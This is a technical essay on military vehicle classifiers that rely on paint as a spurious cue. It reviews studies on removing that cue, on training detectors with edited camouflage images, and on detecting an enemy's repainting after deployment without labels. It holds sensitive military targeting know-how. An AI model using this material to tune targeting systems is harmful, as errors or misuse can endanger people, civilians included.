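The formula gives every image the same position along the paint direction, v, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell vehicles apart. To find v, developers should compare green tanks with tan tanks, because comparing all green vehicles with all tan ones would mix paint with vehicle type. The method also removes some of the shape information if the paint and shape directions are not at right angles.

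In the worked example, deleting paint leaves a classifier that identifies shape correctly 80% of the time. A real network may do worse, because learning shape would have improved its training accuracy little while paint was available. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) measures the effect of such a deletion on concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for recognisable concepts, such as "hooked beak", and then predict the class from those scores.

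One of their datasets shows waterbirds mostly against water and land birds mostly against land. Six people looked through the concepts and marked those that seemed spurious. The researchers then compared four versions of two models, one using image patches as concepts and the other using CLIP to score concepts described in words. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background:

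| Version | Image patches | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then retraining with new weights and altered images | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing concepts without retraining made the CLIP model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra think this was because the model used only 10 to 30 concepts and so depended on the background. After ordinary retraining, the model relied on the background again through other concepts. The original model's main concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake", and after removal and retraining, "water" took their place. A vehicle classifier that lost the concept "green paint" might similarly come to rely on "woodland" or "summer" if those were also linked to tanks.

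The last version in the table prevents this by using the marked concepts to reweight the data. A small model learns to distinguish real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If the model assigns an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the image's weight is η / (1 − η). In the worked example, with paint as the marked concept, a perfect version of this model would give conflict images a weight of 10 and the others 0.53, the same ratio of 19 to 1 as before. The method also alters images with low weights, for instance by blending in a picture of a marked concept, so that the concept stops predicting the label.

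The CLIP results varied widely. The 51.9% had a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting without altered images did slightly better on that model, at 55.6%. In a separate test on photographs of faces, where a language model chose the concepts to remove, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Five corrections compared

In April 2026 Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five corrections under conditions similar to a small military dataset. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five image collections, four of them in two versions with different imbalances. Each of those eight versions had 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two in each rare group. One collection contained tissue slides from two hospitals whose images differed in colour. In the version where hospital and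 diagnosis agreed 98% of the time, the uncorrected network scored 99% on validation images but 55.3% on a balanced test set.

The figures below average the published results over all nine versions, using correct group labels for the methods that need them:

| Correction | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced images | 68.8% | 35.8% |
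| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the cue's direction (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalising sensitivity to that direction (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Adding checked, altered images (CFKD) | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The most successful method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set under its original label. For example, the generator might turn a tan truck green, the classifier would misclassify it as a tank, and the expert would label it a truck. CFKD is the only one of the five methods that can work when each vehicle type appears in only one paint scheme. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO need images of every combination of vehicle type and paint scheme, and the two methods that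 use the cue's direction need at least one type photographed in both schemes.

Several features of the comparison favour CFKD. A model trained on balanced data served as the expert, which gave the method information that was not in the training images. Last-layer retraining had to reuse 32 training images in most cases, and the network usually classified those perfectly already. On the one collection that supplied 372 balanced images, last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Bender also helped devise CFKD. On the second version of the tissue slides, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

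The tiny validation groups caused trouble for every method that required choosing among many settings. A network that guesses will classify both images in a two-image group correctly 25% of the time, so about five of 20 such networks would look perfect by luck. Developers who find a few extra tan tanks should therefore keep some for validation.

The researchers also had trouble finding the groups. Automatic clustering of saliency maps almost never gave usable labels, and even when they marked out the clusters by hand, they got good enough labels for only five of the nine versions. This should matter less for camouflage patterns, which people can label by eye. The study covered only two-class tasks and no vehicles, so its ranking can suggest what to try first but may not hold for camouflage.

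### The TNO study of camouflaged vehicles

The most relevant test on military vehicles is in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. Researchers at TNO and Radboud University adapted GroundingDINO, a detector pretrained on large public image collections, using 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of the types in camouflage: 93 with foliage, 141 with nets and 69 with multi-spectral materials. Most of the test photographs were taken close up from the ground, so identifying the vehicle was harder than finding it.

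To prepare the detector for camouflage, the researchers asked two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, to add it to the training photographs. Each model produced 1,080 edited images. For comparison, they also covered 20% to 40% of the original images with plain black bars. They trained each version three times, and the scores below are average mAP. Edited or barred images made up 25% of the training mix except in the last row, where they made up half:

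| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Nets | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With edits from an adapted Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
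| The same, half the mix | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

The baseline detector lost almost 30 points on camouflaged vehicles, and training on the Qwen edits recovered 13 of them. Black bars recovered about 6, so some of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The realistic camouflage in the Qwen edits had its largest advantage over the bars on foliage, at 15.6 points. Combining the edits with black bars gave the same score as the edits alone, 69.9.

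More edited images did not help. When the training set contained only edited images, the detector scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles with Qwen's edits and 30.0 with Flux's, probably because it had learned the editing models' artefacts. Removing the roughly 10% of edits with obvious faults made no meaningful difference. The researchers compared the mixtures on the test photographs, so the best mixture's score of 69.9 may be slightly too high.

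The 13-point gain has an approximate 95% margin of error of 4 points, based on three runs per version, so the improvement is clear. On vehicles without camouflage, the gain was 1 point with a margin of 5 points, so the study found no sign of a loss but could have missed a small one.

The results for multi-spectral camouflage are less certain. Qwen's edits lowered the score by 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about 8. The model had apparently learned little about how this material looks, and the researchers adapted it using 14 pairs of images with and without the camouflage. When the new edits made up half the mix, the score rose to 79.8, which was 4.4 points above the baseline, with a margin of error of about 5. An editing model may need similar adaptation before it can reproduce an unusual military paint scheme.

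#### Why multi-spectral camouflage cost less

Before any correction, multi-spectral camouflage lowered the score by 11.2 points, nets by 26.2 and foliage by 32.5. According to the researchers, foliage and nets had a larger effect because they break up a vehicle's outline, whereas multi-spectral material changes its surface but leaves most edges and contours visible. A detector that relied mainly on surface appearance should have lost more when the surface changed, so the result suggests that in these close-up pictures the detector recognised vehicles largely by shape and partly by surface.

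However, the three kinds of camouflage are not fully comparable, because the multi-spectral photographs show only four of the seven vehicle types (the CV90, M1A2, Leopard 2 and Fennek). Six of the seven types share a similar layout of hull, tracks, turret and gun barrel. The exception, the Fennek, is among the four, so this subset may be easier to recognise than the full seven. Suppose the baseline detector scored 90 on these four types without camouflage and 82 on the other three. The average across all seven types would still be 86.6, but the true multi-spectral loss would be 14.6 points instead of 11.2.

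Another difference has the opposite effect. Real multi-spectral covers often hide parts of the wheels and barrel, so some of the loss may come from missing shape rather than the changed surface.

Even a precise figure would not measure how much a swap of paint schemes could reduce accuracy, because the multi-spectral surface was unfamiliar to the detector but did not imitate the usual paint of another vehicle type. A classifier could handle an unfamiliar surface fairly well and still mistake a tank for a truck when the tank is painted the tan it has learned to associate with trucks.

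### The price of ignoring paint

Paint is useful until the enemy changes it, so a classifier that ignores it may lose accuracy in the meantime. In the worked example, such a classifier is right 80% of the time whatever the paint, while the original one starts at 95%. If a share s of the vehicles switches to the other type's usual colour, the original classifier's accuracy is

95% × (1 − s) + 5% × s = 95% − 90% × s

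The accuracy of the classifier that relies on paint falls to 80% when s = 15/90, or one in six. Ignoring paint therefore gives higher accuracy only when more than one vehicle in six has swapped patterns. If the enemy repaints at random, half of the repainted vehicles end up in the expected colour, so the threshold rises to one in three. By the same arithmetic, ignoring paint gives higher average accuracy over a year if a complete swap lasts more than two months.

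Average accuracy doesn't show how the enemy might respond or whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. An enemy that learns the classifier relies on paint has a reason to repaint, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to how many vehicles will change. The classifier that ignores paint is 80% confident and 80% accurate under every paint scheme, while the original remains 86% confident even when it is right only 5% of the time.

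The threshold depends heavily on how accurately the classifier can identify vehicles by shape. If shape alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, ignoring paint improves accuracy once more than one vehicle in 18 has swapped paint. If shape alone is right 95% of the time, ignoring paint doesn't reduce accuracy even before any vehicles have swapped.

The TNO result shows that relying less on paint does not have to make a detector worse on familiar vehicles. In the worked example, giving up paint must lose information because the shape reading is fixed at 80%. In the TNO photographs, most vehicles were large and clear, and their shapes probably contained enough information to tell the types apart, so training on altered surfaces could improve the detector's use of shape enough to make up for the paint. The worked example also gives a reason to expect this improvement, since learning shape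 lowers the loss about five times as much once paint is uninformative.

The TNO detector could still use paint, though, because three quarters of its training mix was unedited photographs, which kept any link between surface and type. Its scores show that a detector can learn to handle new surfaces without a clear loss on old ones, at least at close range. Relying less on paint will probably still reduce accuracy on small, blurred or half-hidden vehicles, where paint supplies information that the visible shape lacks.

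Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show mathematically that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when every label occurs equally often with every value of the feature. Removing one can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features, so developers who correct for paint should repeat their tests for background and season. These results concern models with more parameters than training examples, which include most image networks. Khani and Liang also found that robust self-training can avoid the overall loss of accuracy. In this method, a first model labels extra examples and a second learns from them without the feature. With vehicles, the first model's labels could depend on the paint, so developers would have to check them on the conflict group.

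### New patterns one at a time

When an enemy introduces a new scheme, the obvious response is to add pictures of it to the training set. This teaches the classifier about that scheme but leaves its use of all the others unchanged. Suppose stripes appear equally often on tanks and trucks in the worked example:

| Training | Old paint | Colours swapped | Stripes | Next new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
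| Original data | 95% | 5% | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| Striped trucks added | 95% | 5% | 50% | Unpredictable |
| Striped tanks and trucks added equally | 95% | 5% | 80% | Unpredictable |
| Paint made uninformative | 80% | 80% | 80%, if the shape stays readable | 80%, if the shape stays readable |

In the second row, the classifier labels every striped vehicle a truck. Adding equal numbers of striped vehicles of both types removes that error, but the classifier still relies on green and tan. Adding patterns one at a time keeps the accuracy gained from paint while the enemy's patterns stay the same, but the developers can add a new pattern only after the enemy has started using it.

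Hofmeijer and colleagues distinguish diversification, which widens the range of training images, from alignment, which tries to make a network's internal representation insensitive to changes in appearance. They warn that diversified training images may still miss conditions the detector will meet, because nobody can anticipate every variation. Anticipating variations is even harder when an enemy chooses its own paint.

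Alignment can remove information about shape when paint and vehicle type are linked. In one common version, a second network learns to predict an image's domain, here its paint scheme, from the classifier's internal representation, while the classifier learns a representation that makes this prediction fail. In the worked example's data, a shape reading that is right 80% of the time also gives the right colour 77% of the time, because most tanks are green. Hiding all information about paint would therefore mean hiding information about shape. Developers would have to balance the data first or compare vehicles only within each type. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that this version of alignment has brought limited gains for detectors, in which the background tends to dominate the image as a whole.

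Repainting every type in many patterns is the more practical way to make paint uninformative, and it also trains the classifier to recognize shapes under unfamiliar markings. The classifier could still fail on a pattern unlike any it was trained on. Developers can check for this by leaving one family of patterns, such as stripes, out of training and using it in the repaint test. A low flip rate on that family is better evidence that the classifier ignores paint than a low flip rate on patterns from its training set.

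## Noticing new camouflage after deployment

Even a retrained classifier can fail on new paint, so its operators need to notice when the enemy repaints. Accuracy is hard to monitor because calculating it requires the true type of each vehicle. In the field, operators learn this only if they later inspect the wreck, get a closer look or identify the vehicle from another source, which may take weeks or never happen. The vehicles they do check are also a biased sample, because nobody goes back to a truck that the system missed. Basci and colleagues note that monitoring methods based on true labels have limited practical use because such labels are usually unavailable.

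The enemy also decides when to repaint its vehicles. It could wait until the start of an offensive, when sightings come fastest and analysts have the least time to check them. A classifier's high accuracy last month is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate next month.

### Signals from a single classifier

If recent images have no labels, developers can compare them, or the classifier's responses to them, with a reference set from before deployment. The simplest signal is the classifier's confidence, but it may fall only slightly. In the worked example of green tanks and tan trucks, swapping the colours lowers mean confidence only from 95% to 86%, and random paint lowers it to 91%.

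Mean confidence understates the change after a camouflage swap. The classifier is less confident when the paint and its reading of the shape point to different classes, and the share of such images rises from 23% to 77% after the swap. Developers should therefore look at the whole distribution of confidence, although in a real classifier the high and low levels would overlap because confidence also varies with distance and light.

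Confidence can also fall for harmless reasons. Suppose a week of mist makes the shape reading no better than guessing, while the paint stays the same. Mean confidence falls to 91%, as it does with random paint, but accuracy stays at 95%. A classifier that used only paint would remain 95% confident however the enemy rearranged green and tan. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) similarly argues that confidence in language models fails to reveal the errors a model makes with certainty.

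Another signal is an image's distance from the training data, usually measured in the network's internal representation. It suits new patterns such as stripes but may miss a swap, which combines familiar colours with familiar shapes. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how a familiar cue can make a strange image look normal. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds, then tested several scores for flagging pictures of water or land with no bird. They set each threshold so that 95% of ordinary bird pictures passed. With one score, 60% of the birdless pictures also passed when the background had been unrelated to the bird type in training, and 74% when it had matched the bird type in 90% of training pictures.

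A distance score was much better at flagging unfamiliar images when they contained no familiar cue. When the background matched the bird in 70% of training images, the score missed fewer than 1% of unrelated pictures, such as house numbers, but 69% of pictures of water and land without birds. The closest military equivalent is a vehicle type that is missing from the training data but painted a familiar green, which could be mistaken for an ordinary tank.

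The mix of predicted types is also easy to track. In the worked example, the classifier calls half the vehicles tanks both before and after a swap, so tracking the mix would not reveal the swap. If only 20% of the vehicles were tanks, the share predicted to be tanks would rise from 23% to 77%. But the mix would also change if the enemy sent more tanks.

Explanations of a classifier's predictions can reveal changes that don't show up in the mix of predictions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the simple case of a model that adds two numbers whose ranges are swapped. The mix of predictions stays the same, but the contribution of each number changes. The paper's method computes these contributions, as SHAP values, for old and new data, then trains a second model to tell the two sets of values apart. If the second model can't, the classifier is probably using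 its inputs as it did before.

That second model is linear, so it would miss the swap in the worked example. Paint favours "tank" for half the vehicles both before and after the swap, and so does the shape reading. Only the combination of the two changes, which a linear model cannot detect here but a more flexible one could. Mougan and colleagues worked with tables of data, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls the method's usefulness for images an open question. It also says that pure concept shift does not affect the model's behaviour. A swap is pure concept shift for a classifier that uses only paint, so the classifier's explanations would stay the same too.

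### Disagreement between a paint reader and a shape reader

A second model helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose developers run two models on every image, a paint reader that names the vehicle type from paint alone and a shape reader that uses only shape. If q is the share of vehicles whose paint still follows the old rule, the two models disagree on this share of images:

disagreement = 20% × q + 80% × (1 − q) = 80% − 60% × q

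That is 23% with the old paint, 50% with random paint and 77% after a swap. Since the original classifier always follows paint, its accuracy equals q, and developers can estimate it without a single label:

accuracy = (80% − disagreement) / 60%

The estimate holds only while the shape reader is right 80% of the time. In the week of mist, disagreement would rise to 50% and the formula would put accuracy at 50%, although it would still be 95%.

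The table compares the signals for three paint changes. The last column assumes that the classifier and the paint reader treat stripes as green, which a real network might not do.

| Signal | Colours swapped | Random green and tan | Stripes on every vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence (95% before) | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Distance from training data | Little change | Little change | Large change |
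| Share predicted "tank" (50% before) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Explanation of each cue separately | No change | No change | Paint always favours "tank" |
| Disagreement (23% before) | 77% | 50% | 50% |

Disagreement between the readers across many vehicles reveals a change in camouflage, but an answer they agree on can still be wrong. With the old paint, they are right on 98.7% of the vehicles they agree about. After a swap, they are wrong on 83% of the vehicles they agree about, because they now agree mostly when the shape reader has made a mistake.

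*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested whether labelled data can help find cases where models agree on a wrong answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, tools trained on labels from the target data scored 0.73 to 0.82, while those trained on other datasets scored 0.64 to 0.66. Labels from an earlier campaign may therefore be a poor substitute for labels from the current one.

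#### Building the two readers

Two copies of the same classifier would not work, because both would probably rely on paint and make the same errors. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that combining models helps when a spurious cue is weakly linked to several classes rather than strongly linked to one wrong class. Tan paint that points to "truck" is the strong kind of cue.

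*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (Jain, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021) shows how to build models that differ more. Its shape models received only the edges in each image, and its texture model could use only small patches. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between which images each model in a pair classified correctly was 0.55 to 0.66 for pairs with the same design, but 0.14 for the texture model and one of the shape models.

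Because camouflage blotches have edges too, a shape reader built this way could still respond to paint. A classifier that has been retrained on vehicles in many patterns and has passed a repaint test is a safer choice. A thermal camera can also provide a second reading, unless the new paint or covering changes the vehicle's heat signature. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) offer a more automatic approach in *Agree to Disagree*. They train several models to agree on the training data but disagree on other images, which pushes the models towards different cues.

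#### Disagreement within one network

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid building a separate second model. Their method, D3M, gives a network a last layer that represents many plausible sets of weights instead of one:

1. On familiar images, draw many alternative sets of answers from the network and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's main answers.
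2. Repeat this on many random samples to learn how high that rate normally goes.
3. Calculate the same rate for a batch of new images, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the normal values.

The researchers compared D3M with seven other methods on data where accuracy was known to have fallen. In one test, photographs from CIFAR-10 gave way to a newer, subtly different collection. In another, tissue slides came from hospitals that stained them differently. The figures show how often some of the methods raised an alarm, with a false alarm rate set at 10%:

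| Method | Photographs, 10 images | Photographs, 50 images | Slides, 10 images | Slides, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron (trains new models to disagree) | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Several separately trained networks | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Distance from training data | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% |
| Change in the model's outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

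The distance measure worked on 50 slides with a new stain, a change similar to a new paint colour. But it was useless for detecting the subtler change in the photographs.

The mathematical guarantee for D3M assumes that there is no concept shift, and it covers only alternative models that are about as accurate as the original on the old data. The second limit matters for paint because it excludes the worked example's less accurate shape reader, the one model that would expose a swap. The working version of D3M would probably still respond to a swap, because it samples answers in proportion to the network's scores, and those scores become less certain. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that varying only the last layer produces alternatives that mostly agree.

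### How many sightings it takes

A few disagreements can occur by chance, so an alarm should be based on enough vehicles. The next table shows how many independent vehicles the paint and shape readers must process to distinguish each change from the old paint, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. The last column gives the number needed if someone also establishes each vehicle's true type and counts the original classifier's errors.

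| Change | Disagreement | Vehicles without labels | Vehicles with known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours swapped | 77% | 9 | 1 |
| Random green and tan | 50% | 35 | 11 |
| One vehicle in ten swapped | 28% | About 700 | About 110 |

For a full swap, the rule is to raise an alarm if the readers disagree on at least five of nine vehicles. For random paint, the threshold is 13 of 35. Telling a swap from random paint also takes 35 vehicles. Gradual repainting is much harder to notice. Swapping the camouflage on one vehicle in ten lowers accuracy from 95% to 86%, but the readers would need hundreds of sightings to show the change.

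Trucks in one convoy may all have come from the same workshop, so it is safer to count convoys or units than vehicles.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. The rule for random paint has a false alarm rate of about 4%, so a team that applied it to a new batch every day would get about 15 false alarms a year. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured this problem with five common monitoring methods. Each method compared daily batches of census records with a reference set over 30 days in which nothing changed. One popular index, which sorts values into ten bins and compares the counts, raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, but on only 1.6 days on average when they had 200.

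The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions at the point where they differ most, gave false alarms on less than one day in 30 at every batch size and detected up to 90% of days with a strong change. Another method almost never gave a false alarm but detected almost nothing. Singh reports that stricter thresholds reduced false alarms but led to more missed changes, although the detailed results show the same number of false alarms either way. The study used no images, so its batch sizes are not targets for vehicle recognition. A quiet front may produce fewer than 50 vehicle sightings a day, so developers should test any monitoring tool on unchanged data in batches of that size.

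### Finding out what changed

An alarm is more useful if it identifies which property changed. *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to recognise named properties in an image, such as shape, size and position, then tests whether the distribution of each property differs between old and new images. Each property's score is its test statistic divided by the sum of the statistics for all properties, so the property that changed most has the highest score.

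They tried this on computer-generated shapes. When they changed the size or position of the shapes, which had nothing to do with the label, the method detected the change and identified the right property. Methods that used only the classifier's outputs mostly missed these changes, even with large samples. This could help with stripes, because the method could report a new pattern before anyone knew whether it affected the classifier. But it needs training images labelled for every property, and it would miss a swap, because a swap leaves the mix of colours and the mix of shapes unchanged.

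In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) train a model to tell images taken before a change from images taken after it, then apply ordinary explanation methods to that model. If the model does no better than guessing, there is no evidence of a change. In the worked example, a model that uses both paint and shape could assign 77% of images to the correct period after a swap, given equal numbers from each period. Shuffling either the paint or the shape readings between images would lower this to 50%, which shows that the combination of paint and shape has changed.

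The method needs a separate alarm to estimate when the change happened. A model trained on real images could also use fallen leaves or the effects of a new camera to tell when an image was taken. Developers should compare images from similar places and seasons, or crop them closely around the vehicles.

*Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, by Roberts, Hinder and colleagues, adds concepts that software discovers for itself, so nobody has to list the properties first. In one example, white wolves and grey foxes replaced red wolves and arctic foxes in a stream of 500 images. The software picked out patches typical of each period, such as the body of a red wolf before the change and the body of a white wolf after it. Over 50 repetitions with wolves and foxes, the underlying model assigned 79% of images to the correct period, and a version that used only the most important concept in each image assigned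 77% correctly. The animals differ partly in coat colour, much as vehicles differ in paint, but whole kinds of animal appeared and disappeared. A swap of existing colours would be harder to describe with such concepts.

Basci and colleagues express changes as rules that can combine several properties. They removed all the men with earrings from a set of photographs, then trained a network to tell men from women. Its accuracy was 98% on ordinary images and 89% on men with earrings. One of the extracted rules marked an image as new if it showed earrings, a beard and no lipstick. A similar rule for vehicles might be "tan and tank-shaped", which an analyst would need to know after a swap. The result depended on accurate labels for each property, and the researchers assumed that another method had already found the affected images.

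### The Army Research Laboratory study

None of the examples above of methods for explaining change used military vehicles. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models* did, but it tested an alarm and retraining instead of an explanation. Garcia-Rubio and Heck worked on the study with colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, which supported it, and two universities. They used a version of YOLO trained on thousands of images, with targets that included tanks and people.

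Their method combines the images, the detector's confidence and corrections from human users into a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each kind of target. This value alerts users when performance drops and helps them decide when to retrain. The team tested the detector on 200 images, had people correct its answers and retrained it on the corrections, and accuracy improved by 3%.

The human corrections are the most promising part of the design for camouflage, because they can reveal a camouflage swap even if the detector remains confident. A single value for "tank" could still hide the problem if most tanks kept their old paint, so developers should calculate one for each pattern. The 3% gain is weak evidence for the retraining step. If a detector were right on 80% of 200 test images, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. The study also does not show how the method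 would respond to new paint.

### From an alarm to a new model

Someone who knows the vehicles should look at the images before anyone changes the system. In the worked example, once disagreement exceeds 32%, the formula puts the original classifier's accuracy below 80%, which favors switching to the shape reader. Switching would raise accuracy from 50% to 80% with random paint, but lower it from 95% to 50% in the week of mist, when disagreement is just as high. An analyst could tell mist from new paint within minutes.

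The analyst should see a random sample as well as the images on which the readers disagree, because after a swap the readers are usually wrong when they agree. The analyst should work away from the fighting, since an operator has only seconds to decide. Nguyen and colleagues recommend clear rules for human intervention and suggest that hospitals have a committee regularly review the alarms. An army would need a faster process, with a named person on duty who has the authority to restrict the model.

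That person has several options short of turning the system off:

- If the paint has changed but the shapes are still readable, use the shape reader until a new model is ready.
- If neither reader is reliable, let the detector mark vehicles but hide the type names, and have people identify them.
- If the model may be confusing civilian vehicles with military ones, withdraw it from any task where its answer could influence an attack.

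The team should agree on these rules before deployment, including how many checked errors trigger each step.

Meanwhile, other people can collect images of the new paint on as many vehicle types as possible and record the details that an audit of the training data requires. At least two people should label each vehicle's type independently, using other views or sensors where possible. The team should set some of the images aside for testing.

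Jain and colleagues had a shape model and a texture model supply labels for each other on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. A new model trained on those labels reached 74% accuracy, compared with 65% when two standard models supplied the labels. After a camouflage swap, however, a model that relies on paint would supply the wrong label 95% of the time, so its labels should not enter the training set. Even a model that relies on shape would mislabel one vehicle in five.

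After retraining the model, the team can first run the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's answers. This takes longer but can reveal new faults, such as the model having learned to associate stripes with trucks.

The main quantity to measure is the delay between the first vehicle in new paint and the arrival of a working model in the field. The enemy controls the paint and the timing, but the defenders can shorten this delay. If the enemy swaps its colours every T days and each response takes d days, the original classifier's average accuracy is

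95% − 90% × d / T

for any d shorter than T. With a swap every 60 days and a delay of 16 days, the average is 71%. If the delay is as long as the interval between repaints, accuracy stays at 5%.

The delay also shows where effort would help most. Suppose the system sees five independent vehicles a day. Nine sightings then take about two days, and suppose that checking, labelling, retraining and distribution take 14 more, within the range of days to weeks that RAND estimated for responses to attacks. Over those 16 days, the system sees 80 vehicles:

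| Response | Vehicles misidentified |
|---|---|
| Keep the old classifier until the new one arrives | 76 |
| Halve the 14 days | About 45 |
| Use the shape reader from day 2 | About 24 |

A tested fallback model prevents more errors here than retraining twice as fast. It does not reduce errors in the first two days, because those depend on how quickly someone notices the new camouflage.

Developers can measure how long they take to respond to new camouflage before an enemy changes its patterns. In a system set aside for exercises, one team could add images of repainted vehicles to the incoming stream without warning and time each step until a corrected model is running. The team should record the times to the alarm, the decision and the new model separately, since a different group is responsible for each.
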